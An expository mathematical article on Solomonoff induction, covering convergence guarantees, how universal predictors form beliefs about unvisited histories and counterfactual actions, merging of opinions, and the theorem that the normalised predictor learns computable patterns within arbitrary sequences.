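# Off-sequence prediction and counterfactual beliefs of Solomonoff inductors

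## Universal prediction and three kinds of unobserved event

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The method assumes only that some computable process, possibly with some randomness, produces the sequence. It gives every such process a starting weight, higher for those with short descriptions, and updates the weights as symbols arrive. No computer can carry this out exactly, so theorists use it as an ideal to compare practical learning methods against.

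The best-known property of Solomonoff induction is that its predictions become correct along the sequence it observes. A weather forecaster who watches the sky every day learns how often it rains, but a doctor who gives every patient the same drug never finds out what another drug would have done. A Solomonoff inductor (any system that predicts by this method) can be in either position, but the classic proof of this property covers only the first.

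### The universal predictor

Sequence prediction works in rounds. In round $t$, the predictor has seen the symbols $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and then sees the actual one. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, uses the weather as an example, with a 1 for each day of rain and a 0 for each day of sun. A source μ, unknown to the predictor, generates the sequence and fixes the true probability of each symbol given the ones before it. The source may be deterministic, like a program that prints the digits of π, or random, like a coin flip.

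Solomonoff's construction starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The version that matters here reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time, with no way to erase. Now feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. Most of the resulting programs do nothing of interest, but some print something. The *universal predictor* M gives each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

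$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine U print x, perhaps with more after it. (Each program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that nothing enters the sum twice.) To predict, one divides: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

Short programs contribute most to M. If a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, M assigns a string of a million zeros a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, compared with $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ for fair coin flips.

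The usual measure of simplicity in this field is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million ones has a small K, while a typical record of a million coin flips has a K of about a million because no program much shorter than the record can print it. For a source μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant (Hutter, 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*), though the constant may not be small.

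Some programs print 0110 and then run forever without printing anything else. If M(0110) were 0.010, then M(01100) might be 0.004 and M(01101) might be 0.005, and the missing 0.001 would be the chance that the output stops there. M is therefore a *semimeasure*, meaning that the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than the probability of the string itself. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, this gap stands for the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts such readings because one could write the end of the universe into the sequence as another symbol. He regards the gaps as mainly a technical necessity.

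Semimeasures are needed because of computability. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all possible programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ to its estimate whenever a program of length $\ell$ prints x. The estimate never decreases and converges to M(x), but one never learns how large the remaining error is. Semimeasures that can be approximated in this way are called *lower semicomputable*. A program can list all of them, but no program can list all and only the computable probability measures. M can therefore also be described, up to a constant factor, as a weighted average of all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, each with weight about $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

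The *normalised predictor*, M_norm, closes the gaps by rescaling M at each step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to one. In the example above, 0.004 and 0.005 become 4/9 and 5/9. Leike (2016) defines this operation in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and notes that it preserves the ratio between the two probabilities.

The second description also implies M's most useful property, dominance. One assignment P *dominates* another, Q, if P(x) is at least some fixed positive constant times Q(x) for every string x. M dominates every semimeasure in its mixture because each one is a term in the average, so M(x) is at least about $2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$. The constant can be tiny, but it stays fixed as the string grows, so the ratio $\nu(x)/M(x)$ is bounded for every $\nu$ in the mixture.

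### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable source μ generates the sequence, M's predictions converge to μ's. In the form that Hutter gives,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{x'_t}\big(M(x'_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x'_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + \text{constant}.$$

The sum adds up the squared difference between M's probability and the true probability for every possible next symbol, over infinitely many steps. Its expected value is at most about K(μ) ln 2. The expectation **E** averages over the sequences that μ might produce, each weighted by its probability under μ.

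The proof relies mainly on dominance, the property that M(x) is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, up to a constant factor. It measures predictors by logarithmic loss, which is large when a predictor gave a low probability to what then happened. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds that of the true source by at most about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units (ln 2 ≈ 0.69), however long the sequence. In natural units, the expected excess loss at each step is at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the expected total squared error is also at most about K(μ) ln 2.

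If a 100-bit program describes the source, the bound on M's total expected squared error is 100 × 0.693, or about 69, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, M's probability for a given symbol can be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 6,900 steps on average, out of infinitely many. The theorem does not identify those steps. The bound also depends on which errors are summed. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states it for one of the two symbols of a binary sequence, which halves it to about 35. M_norm obeys the same bound as M because rescaling never lowers a string's probability and so preserves dominance.

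Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computable predictor can converge on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This construction is itself a computation, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Sterkenburg also points out that it is still an assumption about the world, though a very broad one, that a computable source produces the data.

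The theorem is general, but it requires a computable μ for the whole sequence and averages only over sequences that μ actually produces. The simplest kind of unobserved event satisfies both restrictions, while other kinds violate one or the other.

### The symbol that did not come

Suppose the source prints zeros forever. Does the probability M assigns to the next bit being 1 go to zero, as it should?

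M's probabilities for symbols that fail to appear also converge, and their total error is finite, because the inner sum in the theorem runs over every possible next symbol. A more direct argument is that M's probabilities for the next symbol sum to at most one, so once 0 has nearly all of the probability, almost none is left for any other symbol.

A predictor can be wrong about symbols that do not occur if its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to more than one. Hutter's 2005 paper is mainly about one such predictor, which uses only the shortest program for each string, whereas M sums over all the programs that produce it. On some universal machines, after a run of zeros, this predictor assigns a "probability" of 1 to both 0 and 1 as the next symbol, and continues to do so for a very long time. Its value for the symbol that does not occur is then as wrong as possible, even though its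 value for the symbol that does occur is exactly right.

Even M's error does not shrink smoothly. Hutter's 2009 survey gives a lower bound of order $2^{-K(t)}$ on the probability M assigns to the wrong symbol at step t. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. A program that prints zeros until step one million and then prints a 1 is short and fits every earlier observation, so M must keep some weight on it until the millionth step has passed. M gives much less weight to a 1 at a step whose number has no short description. The probability of the wrong symbol therefore rises at round numbers, although its sum over all steps is finite.

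### Selected bits

In the sequence 001100001100…, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Hutter remarked in 2009 that every child would soon notice this and predict the even bits perfectly, whatever the odd bits were. He listed as an open problem whether Solomonoff's predictor would also learn to do so.

If coin flips decide the odd bits, the theorem applies directly, because "flip, copy, flip, copy" is a computable source with a very short description. But the odd bits may have no computable source, not even a random one. For example, an adversary might choose each of them with full knowledge of M. Then there is no μ to put into the theorem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) makes this point about strategies that specify only part of a process. The rule for the even bits is very simple, but the usual guarantee covers only complete sources. The *selected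 bits* of a sequence are the ones whose values a computable rule determines, while the other bits may be arbitrary. In this example the predictor sees all the even bits, but it never sees a computable source for the odd ones.

The problem also matters without adversaries. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The training data can be written as a single sequence that alternates film files with their labels. The labelling rule is short, but a realistic source of film files would be very complex, and it is not clear what "realistic" would mean. Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of the films and the rule together, so it guarantees little about the labels, which are the only symbols we want to predict.

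When a sequence does not come from a computable source, the choice of universal machine can matter forever. Sterkenburg reports that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Later work has answered Hutter's question about the repeated bits by showing that M can fail on them, while M_norm learns them.

### Histories that never occur

Unlike a predictor, which only observes, an agent also acts, and its actions may affect what it observes next. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary, which describes this interaction as a cycle. At each step the agent takes an *action* and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward (a number whose total the agent tries to maximize). The *history* is the alternating sequence of actions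 and percepts so far. An *environment* assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. A *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's next action from the history.

Suppose an agent with two levers always pulls the left one and always gets a reward of 1. Its history is left, 1, left, 1, and so on. A history that never occurs, such as "left, 1, right", is *unvisited*, so the agent never observes which percept would have followed it.

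Beliefs about a symbol that does not come differ from beliefs about what follows an unvisited history. If the sequence is all zeros, the probability M gives to a 1 after 0000 is a belief of the first kind, and the probabilities it gives to the symbols after 00001 are beliefs of the second kind. M must get the first kind nearly right in the long run. The theorem does not constrain the second kind, because it weights the error after each history by the probability the source gives that history. The source gives 00001 probability zero, so even large errors after it add nothing to the average.

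Writers use "off-sequence" for two kinds of unobserved event. In Hutter's 2005 paper, it refers to a symbol other than the one that occurred, at a step the sequence does reach. Other writers use it for whole histories that never occur. Work on agents has other terms for this second kind. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) uses "counterfactual interaction history", and "off-policy" describes predictions about a policy other than the one the agent follows. Readers of a theorem about off-sequence convergence should check which kind it concerns, because a proof about the first kind does not support a belief about an untaken action.

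Some decisions do not require such beliefs. One of Hutter's examples is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella does not affect the weather, so one forecast of rain serves both options, and the person can check it against the weather whichever they choose. By contrast, a tumour patient's later condition depends on whether the doctor irradiates the tumour or removes it, and only one of the two histories will occur. To compare the treatments, the doctor needs a belief about what would follow each, including the one the patient will not get.

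AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter built on Solomonoff's predictor, uses a version of M that takes actions as inputs and predicts only percepts. Before each action, it calculates the expected total reward for every way of continuing to the end of its lifetime. With two possible actions per step and ten steps left, there are 1,024 possible sequences of actions. The agent will carry out only one of them, but its choice depends on forecasts for all of them.

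An agent's experience with the actions it takes does not guarantee accurate forecasts about the actions it doesn't take. Leike's *Exploration Potential* (2016) considers agents that learn to predict correctly how much reward their own policy will bring. Leike points out that such an agent need not have a true model of its environment or correct values for any other policy. It may therefore never learn the value of the best policy available.

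## Histories that never occur

M's error on the symbol that did not come has a finite total, and for a simple sequence the total is easy to bound. If a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, M gives every run of zeros a probability of at least $2^{-20}$. This probability is the product of M's probabilities for 0 at each step, and an infinite product can stay above $2^{-20}$ only if nearly all of its factors are close to one. More exactly, $1-p \le -\ln p$ for every probability p, so

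$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-M(0\mid 0^{t-1})\big)\;\le\;20\ln 2\approx 13.9,$$

where $0^{t-1}$ is a run of t−1 zeros. M's probabilities for the missing 1 therefore also add up to at most 13.9 over infinitely many steps. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives this bound for every computable sequence, with the length of its shortest program in place of 20.

A predictor that uses only the shortest program for each string lacks this protection. Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity*, still called this predictor's values for the missing symbol "unclear". On the universal machine that Hutter constructed for the 2005 paper, one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, and almost every other 64-bit program prints some number of zeros and then ones. The shortest program for a run of zeros is therefore as long as the shortest program for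 the same run followed by a 1, so the predictor gives the missing 1 a value of one at $2^{64}-2$ steps, about 18 quintillion. M does well on the same machine because it counts all the programs that fit. At step t, about $2^{64}-t$ of the 64-bit programs fit the zeros so far and only one of them prints a 1 next, so M's total error is about 44.

### How slowly the wrong symbol fades

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives a short proof that M's probability for the wrong symbol at step t is at least of order $2^{-K(t)}$. For any program p that prints the sequence up to step t−1, there is a longer program that runs p for t−1 symbols and then prints the wrong one. It consists of a small fixed routine, the shortest description of t, and then p. The added length is K(t) bits plus the length of the routine, so the longer program's weight is a fixed multiple of $2^{-K(t)}$ times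 the weight of p. Summing over every such p shows that the wrong continuation has at least this fraction of the total weight of the programs that fit the data.

For the all-zero sequence, Hutter also proves an upper bound of the same order, so M's probability for a 1 equals $2^{-K(t)}$ up to a constant factor. Suppose that on some machine the number $2^{20}$ has a 12-bit description while a typical number of that size needs 25 bits. M's probability for a 1 is then about 8,000 times higher at step $2^{20}$ than at a typical step nearby. According to Hutter's 2009 survey, this probability goes to zero more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum, such as $1/t^2$.

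Hutter conjectured in the same survey that M_norm obeys a similar lower bound. It does, and one line is enough to show it:

$$M_{norm}(a\mid x)=\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}\;\ge\;\frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}.$$

The inequality holds because M(x0) and M(x1) sum to at most M(x). *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) notes other ways to normalise, but Solomonoff used and defended this one.

### Two predictors that disagree only where no data come

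M never gives the missing 1 a probability of exactly zero, so it also assigns probabilities to whatever would have followed that 1. If the source prints only zeros, the history $0^n1$ (n zeros followed by a 1) never occurs for any n. No published theorem seems to address whether a long run of zeros still pushes M towards a definite belief about the next symbol after $0^n1$, but standard facts about M answer the question.

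Let b be any computable rule that gives a bit b(n) for each number n, such as "always 1" or the nth binary digit of π. Let m be the universal distribution on whole numbers, which gives n a weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$. These weights sum to at most one. Like M, m has a dominance property. Any other list of weights that sums to at most one, and that a program can approximate from below, is at most a constant times m.

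Now build a semimeasure ν that puts weight m(n) on the single sequence

$$0^n\,1\,b(n)\,0\,0\,0\ldots$$

for each n, and mix it with M:

$$M_b=\varepsilon M+(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu ,$$

where ε is a small positive fraction. A program can approximate $M_b$ from below because it can do so for both parts. Also, $M_b(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon M(x)$ for every string x, so $M_b$ dominates everything that M dominates. It is therefore a universal predictor too, and Solomonoff's theorem applies to it.

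To find the probability of b(n) after $0^n1$, one needs the weight of both strings. Only one of ν's sequences begins with $0^n1$, so ν gives weight m(n) to $0^n1$ and the same weight to $0^n1$ followed by b(n). As for M, none of the strings 1, 01, 001, … is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them sum to at most one. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so m dominates them, and $M(0^n1)\le c\,m(n)$ for some constant c. (Hutter's upper bound on the wrong symbol rests on the same step.) Dividing gives

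$$M_b\big(b(n)\mid 0^n1\big)\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m(n)}{\varepsilon c\,m(n)+(1-\varepsilon)\,m(n)}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon c}.$$

The factor m(n) cancels, so the bound is the same for every n.

If c is 1,000 and ε is $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million), then εc is about 0.00095, and $M_b$ assigns b(n) a probability of at least 0.999, however many zeros come before the 1.

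Let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be two such predictors, built with the rules "always 1" and "always 0" respectively. The weight that ν puts on a run of zeros does not depend on b, so $M_1$ and $M_0$ give every run of zeros exactly the same probability, and no run of zeros, however long, can favour one over the other. They also give the same probability to a 1 at each step, so their forecasts along the actual sequence are identical from the beginning, not just in the limit. But after $0^n1$, $M_1$ gives another 1 a probability of at least 0.999, and $M_0$ gives it at most 0.001.

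The change reduces accuracy only slightly on sequences that do occur. For any computable source, mixing in ν raises the bound on total error by at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9. If c were as large as $2^{30}$, setting ε to $2^{-40}$ would still give 0.999, and the bound would rise by 27.7.

The construction can also fix much more than one bit. If ν continues each $0^n1$ with a computable sequence instead of b(n) and zeros, the same calculation gives the whole continuation a probability of at least 0.999.

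A single observation would correct such a belief, but an all-zero source never produces that observation. If $0^n1$ occurred and the opposite of b(n) came next, ν would give that history probability zero. Only the M term would remain, and $M_b$ would predict exactly as M does from then on.

Any two universal predictors agree up to a constant factor on the probability of every string. On a sequence that occurs, this factor limits the total disagreement over infinitely many steps, so for a computable source the disagreement per step must tend to zero. But each history $0^n1$ begins a separate branch, to which the factor applies separately. The predictors can therefore disagree by nearly the full amount it permits on the first symbol after the 1 in each branch. The hypotheses "n zeros, then 11" and "n zeros, then 10" fit the first n zeros equally well, so observing those zeros doesn't change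 the ratio of their prior weights.

### Whether a better universal machine would help

$M_b$ is a genuine Solomonoff predictor, even though it is defined as a mixture and not by a machine fed coin flips. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that the two definitions give the same class of predictors. The machine for $M_b$ is also easy to describe. It reads its input until it reaches either a 1 or twenty zeros in a row. After twenty zeros it passes the rest of the input to the original universal machine, and after a 1 it passes the rest to a machine that generates ν. Every program for the original machine therefore works on the new one with twenty zeros added to the front.

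It is hard to say what is wrong with such a machine, even if nobody would choose it. Hutter's 2005 paper counts a machine as reasonable if programs for another reasonable machine can run on it with a prefix of at most 64 bits, and twenty bits is well under that limit. His 2009 survey lists the search for "natural" universal machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

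Even a solution would not make beliefs about unvisited histories converge. For any computable rule b, a universal predictor M dominates the semimeasure ν built from b, so $M(0^n1\,b(n))$ is at least some constant a times m(n), while $M(0^n1)$ is at most c times m(n). M's probability for b(n) after $0^n1$ is therefore at least a/c for every n. The same argument applies to the opposite rule. If a is one in a million and c is 1,000 for both rules, neither bit's probability ever falls below one in a billion. On the actual sequence, by contrast, the probability of a wrong symbol goes to zero. So if some law made a 1 follow every $0^n1$, a well-chosen machine might give that 1 a high probability, but no universal predictor's probability for it would converge to one.

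Hutter's more practical answer to worries about the choice of machine is to put all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data. This helps to some extent. $M_1$ and $M_0$ disagree only on sequences that begin with a 1 or with a run of zeros followed by a 1. If the data begin with a library whose opening symbols contradict ν, both predictors reduce to M and give identical predictions. Writing the library into ν would restore the disagreement, though a machine with a particular library built in could fairly be called unreasonable. But a library is a finite string, and the argument about a/c still works with a finite string in front. Background knowledge that contains relevant evidence, such as what followed a 1 in other sequences, can make a belief about an unvisited history sensible, but more zeros add nothing to that evidence.

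Another option is to accept only the predictions on which all universal machines agree. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this rule for a theory that uses M to predict an observer's next state. Under this rule, M makes no definite prediction about the symbol after $0^n1$. This is defensible for a pure predictor, but an agent that must compare actions needs a number for each. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it does not take, and that some priors keep it from exploring.

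### What a correct belief would be

So far "correct" has meant agreement with the source. After $0^n1$ the all-zero source μ offers nothing to agree with. Its probability for a further 1 would be

$$\mu(1\mid 0^n1)=\frac{\mu(0^n11)}{\mu(0^n1)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

Sterkenburg likewise notes that a probability measure used as a predictor defines a prediction after every history only if it gives every finite history a positive probability. Otherwise, in a phrase he borrows, the predictor would "go into a coma" when an outcome of probability zero occurs. M avoids this problem because every finite string has some program that prints it. M therefore defines a prediction even after histories that have probability zero under the source, where the source's conditional probabilities are undefined.

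Two programs can produce the same sequence, and so define the same μ, but respond differently to a changed symbol. One prints 0 at every step, whatever came before. The other prints 0 first and then copies the previous symbol. If someone changed the fourth symbol to a 1, the first program would continue with 0 and the second with 1. The correct continuation depends on the mechanism, which μ does not record. A belief about an unvisited history can be true or false only if someone separately specifies a law that covers that history. In the theory of agents, the environment is such a law, so in the two-lever example there is a fact about what reward the right lever would have given, even though the agent never pulls it.

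Even when the true probability is well defined, M may not converge to it. Suppose the source is a fair coin. Every finite history then has a positive probability, and the true probability of a 0 is one half after any of them. With probability one, the coin eventually produces a 1, so beyond some length, the all-zero history never occurs. After a million zeros, M predicts another zero almost with certainty, because the all-zero sequence is computable and M converges on every computable sequence. M's error approaches one half as the run gets longer, for every choice of universal machine.

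This does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, which weights the error after each history by that history's probability. A run of t zeros has probability $2^{-t}$. Being wrong by one half about both symbols after every such run adds at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot\tfrac12=1$$

to the expected total squared error. The bound on that total for a fair coin is a constant that can easily absorb this. A person who used M to ask "what if the coin had come up heads every time so far?" would get a confident answer, but it would be the wrong answer for this coin.

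### Merging of opinions

An older theorem looks at first as if it might do better. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about two probability measures, P and μ, where P gives positive probability to every event to which μ does. If μ generates the data, then with μ-probability one

$$\sup_A\,\big|P(A\mid x_{<t})-\mu(A\mid x_{<t})\big|\;\to\;0,$$

where A ranges over all events, including events about the entire infinite future. The two measures *merge*. Sterkenburg uses this theorem to prove that Bayesian mixtures predict reliably. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves the merging property for M and any computable source, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends merging to mixtures over any countable class of semimeasures.

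Merging is a stronger property than getting the next symbol right, as sunrises illustrate. After n sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule gives probability (n+1)/(n+2) to another. Laplace assumed 1,826,213 sunrises since creation, so his chance of no sunrise tomorrow was 1 in 1,826,215. The same rule gives only an even chance that the sun will rise on every one of the next 1,826,214 days, and no chance that it will rise forever. If the sun does always rise, Laplace's predictions for the next day converge to the truth, but his beliefs about the whole future do not merge with it, because his starting assumptions gave an endless run of sunrises probability zero.

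M assigns a positive probability to the infinite sequence of zeros. After N zeros, M's probability that zeros will continue forever is the limit of $M(0^k)$ as k grows, divided by $M(0^N)$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that this ratio tends to one as N grows, since $M(0^N)$ decreases to the same positive limit.

However, the theorem compares P and μ only after histories that μ produces. Treating the counterfactual as an event A, such as "the next two symbols are 11", does not remove this limit. Suppose that after n zeros, $M_1$ and $M_0$ both give a 1 at the next step a probability of one in a billion. $M_1$ then gives the event "11" at least 0.999 billionths, $M_0$ gives it at most 0.001 billionths, and the true source gives it zero. These probabilities are within a billionth of one another, and the gap closes as n grows, so merging holds even though $M_1$ and $M_0$ disagree about what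 follows a 1.

The belief about what would follow a 1 is the probability of "11" divided by the probability of "1". This ratio is at least 0.999 for $M_1$ and at most 0.001 for $M_0$. Merging forces both probabilities to zero but does not constrain their ratio.

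## Predicting a computable pattern inside a patternless sequence

Solomonoff's theorem and the merging theorem both assume that M dominates the source of the sequence. In the sequences Hutter asked about, each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, but the odd bits are arbitrary, so there may be no such source. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane answered the question in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* by showing that M_norm learns to predict the even bits of every such sequence, while M fails to on some.

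Their practical motive was classification, such as matching images of characters to the codes for those characters. As with the films and their labels, the rule is fairly simple, but the inputs need not come from a simple or even computable process. *Discriminative learning* methods therefore model only the labels, given the inputs. Repeated bits are the smallest example, with the odd bit as the input and the even bit as its label.

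### Why dominance is not enough

M dominates the simple "flip, copy" source, so it assigns a probability of at least a constant times $2^{-n}$ to every 2n-bit string that follows the rule. If the odd bits are coin flips, this bound is enough for Solomonoff's proof. But if an adversary chooses them, some other hypothesis in the mixture may predict the odd bits much better than a coin would, and it can keep its weight even if it predicts the even bits badly.

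A small example comes from cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a blog post with a discussion below it. Take a mixture of two hypotheses with equal starting weights. Hypothesis A holds that all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random, and hypothesis B holds that all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are random. Now feed the mixture nothing but zeros. Each hypothesis loses a factor of two at every bit it treats as random. Just before an even bit, A has lost one more factor than B, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The mixture's probability that the even bit is 0 is then

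$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23 .$$

The probability stays at 2/3 before every even bit, even though a hypothesis with the right rule had half of the starting weight. The post's author originally assumed that the universal prior learns every computable regularity, but retracted this after Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof.

M has an advantage over this mixture because it also contains the hypothesis that all bits are 0. However, M contains infinitely many hypotheses that follow a rule for a while and then break it, and a different one could worsen its prediction at each even bit, so a proof has to bound their combined effect.

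### The theorem for the normalised predictor

A *total computable rule* f is a program that takes any finite string and always stops with 0, 1 or "no prediction". For a sequence in which each bit appears twice in a row, the rule returns the last bit of every odd-length string and makes no prediction after an even-length string. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if f makes infinitely many predictions along an infinite sequence, and all of them are correct, then the probability M_norm gives to the correct bit tends to 1 along the positions where f makes a prediction.

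The theorem holds for every universal machine, whatever the other bits are. Two versions of M_norm must therefore agree in the limit about the even bits, though they may disagree about the odd bits forever.

The proof compares M with the universal distribution m, which applies to finite strings as well as numbers. M(x) measures how easily a program prints something that begins with x, while m(x) measures how easily one prints exactly x and stops. As before, m(x) equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor.

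The first step is to run all programs in parallel, check their output against f, and cut off each output immediately after its first wrong bit. With repeated bits, the output 0011001011… is cut to 00110010, because the eighth bit should have been a 1. A computer can carry out this check because f always stops.

When two programs have had their output cut and one extends the other, their cut outputs are the same, because the longer program prints everything the shorter one does, including the first wrong bit. So only the shorter program needs to stay on the list. No remaining program is the beginning of another, so a run of coin flips can match at most one of them, and their probabilities $2^{-\ell}$ sum to at most one.

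For any string y that first breaks the rule at its last bit, the programs whose cut output is y have total weight M(y). These weights sum to at most one over all such y, and a program can approximate them from below, so m dominates them, meaning that $M(y)\le c\,m(y)$ for some constant c. The earlier bound $M(0^n1)\le c\,m(n)$ is the special case in which the rule is "every bit is 0".

Finally, let x be the history before a selected bit, r the right bit and w the wrong one. A program for xw becomes a program for xr if one adds an instruction to flip the last bit, so m(xw) and m(xr) differ by at most a constant factor. Hence

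$$M_{norm}(w\mid x)=\frac{M(xw)}{M(xw)+M(xr)}\;\le\;\frac{c\,m(xw)}{M(xr)}\;\le\;c'\,\frac{m(xr)}{M(xr)} .$$

The ratio on the right tends to zero along every infinite sequence, by a lemma discussed below. M_norm's two probabilities sum to one, so the right bit's probability tends to one. (The last line of the published proof gives the limit for the wrong bit as 1, which is a misprint for 0.)

Roughly speaking, a program that breaks the rule after one particular history has to specify that entire history, including where it ends. The endpoint is extra information that a program continuing the sequence doesn't need, and this difference becomes decisive as the history grows.

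### Why m(x)/M(x) tends to zero

The lemma is easy to see for very regular and very irregular sequences, but harder for those in between. If a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, $M(0^n)$ never falls below $2^{-20}$, while $m(0^n)$ is about $2^{-K(n)}$ and tends to zero. For a typical record x of n coin flips, M(x) is at least a constant times $2^{-n}$. But a program that prints x and stops must encode the flips and where to stop, so K(x) exceeds n by an amount that grows without limit.

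Lattimore and colleagues took the lemma from an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they cited as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok (2014), who studied the sum of m(x)/M(x) along a sequence, thanked Miller for a copy of the note and restated the result. They also pointed out that m(x)/M(x) need not be small for every long string. For the strings $0^n1$, it stays above a positive constant. This is consistent with the lemma because an infinite sequence can begin with at most one of these strings.

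The theorem on selected bits thus depended on an unpublished proof for fifteen years. Bauwens and Kuznetsov did not find a public version of the lemma either, but they remark that their own method implies it. The idea is to build a semimeasure B for which m(x)/B(x) tends to zero along every sequence, then use the fact that M dominates B.

B can be pictured as water flowing through a branching tree of pipes. At most one unit enters at the empty string, and whatever reaches a string x can flow on to x0 and x1. If a program had the final values of m, it could divide the water at each fork in proportion to the total weight m has on each side. But it can compute only approximations of m that grow over time, so it has to direct water while more weight could still appear on either side.

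For each whole number i, let $C_i=i(i+1)2^i$. The construction goes through the increasing approximations of m in order. Whenever $C_i$ strings along a single branch all have an m-value above $2^{-i}B$, it sends extra water down that branch to the longest of them. It sends the amount δ that is just enough to bring one of the $C_i$ strings down to the threshold. It repeats this until no such group of strings remains, then moves to the next approximation of m.

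One unit of water is enough for all of this. For a fixed i, define the excess at a string x as the amount by which m(x) is above $2^{-i}B(x)$, or zero if it is not above. Only growth in m can create excess, so at most one unit of it ever appears. Sending δ lowers the excess at $C_i$ strings by $2^{-i}\delta$ each, or $i(i+1)\delta$ altogether. The water sent on behalf of i therefore totals at most 1/(i(i+1)), and

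$$\tfrac12+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{12}+\dots=1 .$$

Fewer than $C_i$ strings along any sequence have m(x) above $2^{-i}B(x)$. For i = 10, fewer than 112,640 have a ratio above 1/1,024. Since this holds for every i, m(x)/B(x) tends to zero. A program can approximate B from below, so M is at least a constant times B, and m(x)/M(x) tends to zero too. Bauwens and Kuznetsov set up this argument as a game between a player who places weights and a player who directs the flow, and also use the game to bound the total error on selected bits.

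### If the odd bit had been different

The theorem concerns the even bit after the odd bit that actually occurred. One can also ask whether M_norm becomes confident that the other odd bit, had it occurred, would have been copied. That history is unvisited, but in this case the copying rule determines the correct belief.

If a fair coin chooses the odd bits, then with probability one the predictor's error tends to zero both after the odd bit that came up and after the one that did not. After any history of even length, the source gives 0 and 1 the same probability, so the two errors have the same weight in Solomonoff's theorem. Each error therefore has a finite expected total, which is why it tends to zero.

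If the odd bits are arbitrary, M_norm's predictions may not converge to the copying rule on unvisited histories. The all-zero sequence obeys the rule, and M_norm's probability for the correct even bits converges to 1 along it. The unvisited histories in this case are $0^{2n}1$, and the rule requires another 1 after each. But every universal predictor gives both bits a probability above a fixed positive constant after these histories, for every n, so M_norm's probability for the copy does not converge to 1. The predictor $M_0$, built earlier with the rule "always 0", gives the copy a probability of at most 0.001 even when normalised, although the theorem on selected bits also holds for it.

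The proof does not help here because it bounds the probability of the wrong bit by a multiple of m(x)/M(x), and this ratio stays above a positive constant on the strings $0^n1$. More simply, a run of zeros fits "each even bit repeats the odd bit" and "every bit is 0" equally well. The theorem guarantees that M_norm predicts what the rule requires in the cases that arise, but not that it learns the rule itself.

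### Rules that sometimes run forever

Lattimore and colleagues also extended the theorem to some rules that never stop on certain strings. The rule must still stop on every initial part of the actual sequence and output either a correct prediction or "no prediction".

The example is a sequence that lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. Every program in the list prints something and stops. To predict the bit after a program, the rule runs the program and waits for its output. The rule might wait forever on other strings, because some programs never print anything, but not along the actual sequence. To adapt the proof, one cuts a program's output only after confirming that f stopped at every earlier position without finding an error, and that the last bit is wrong. The strings that matter follow the actual sequence and then differ from it at a selected bit, and for these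 the confirmation always arrives eventually.

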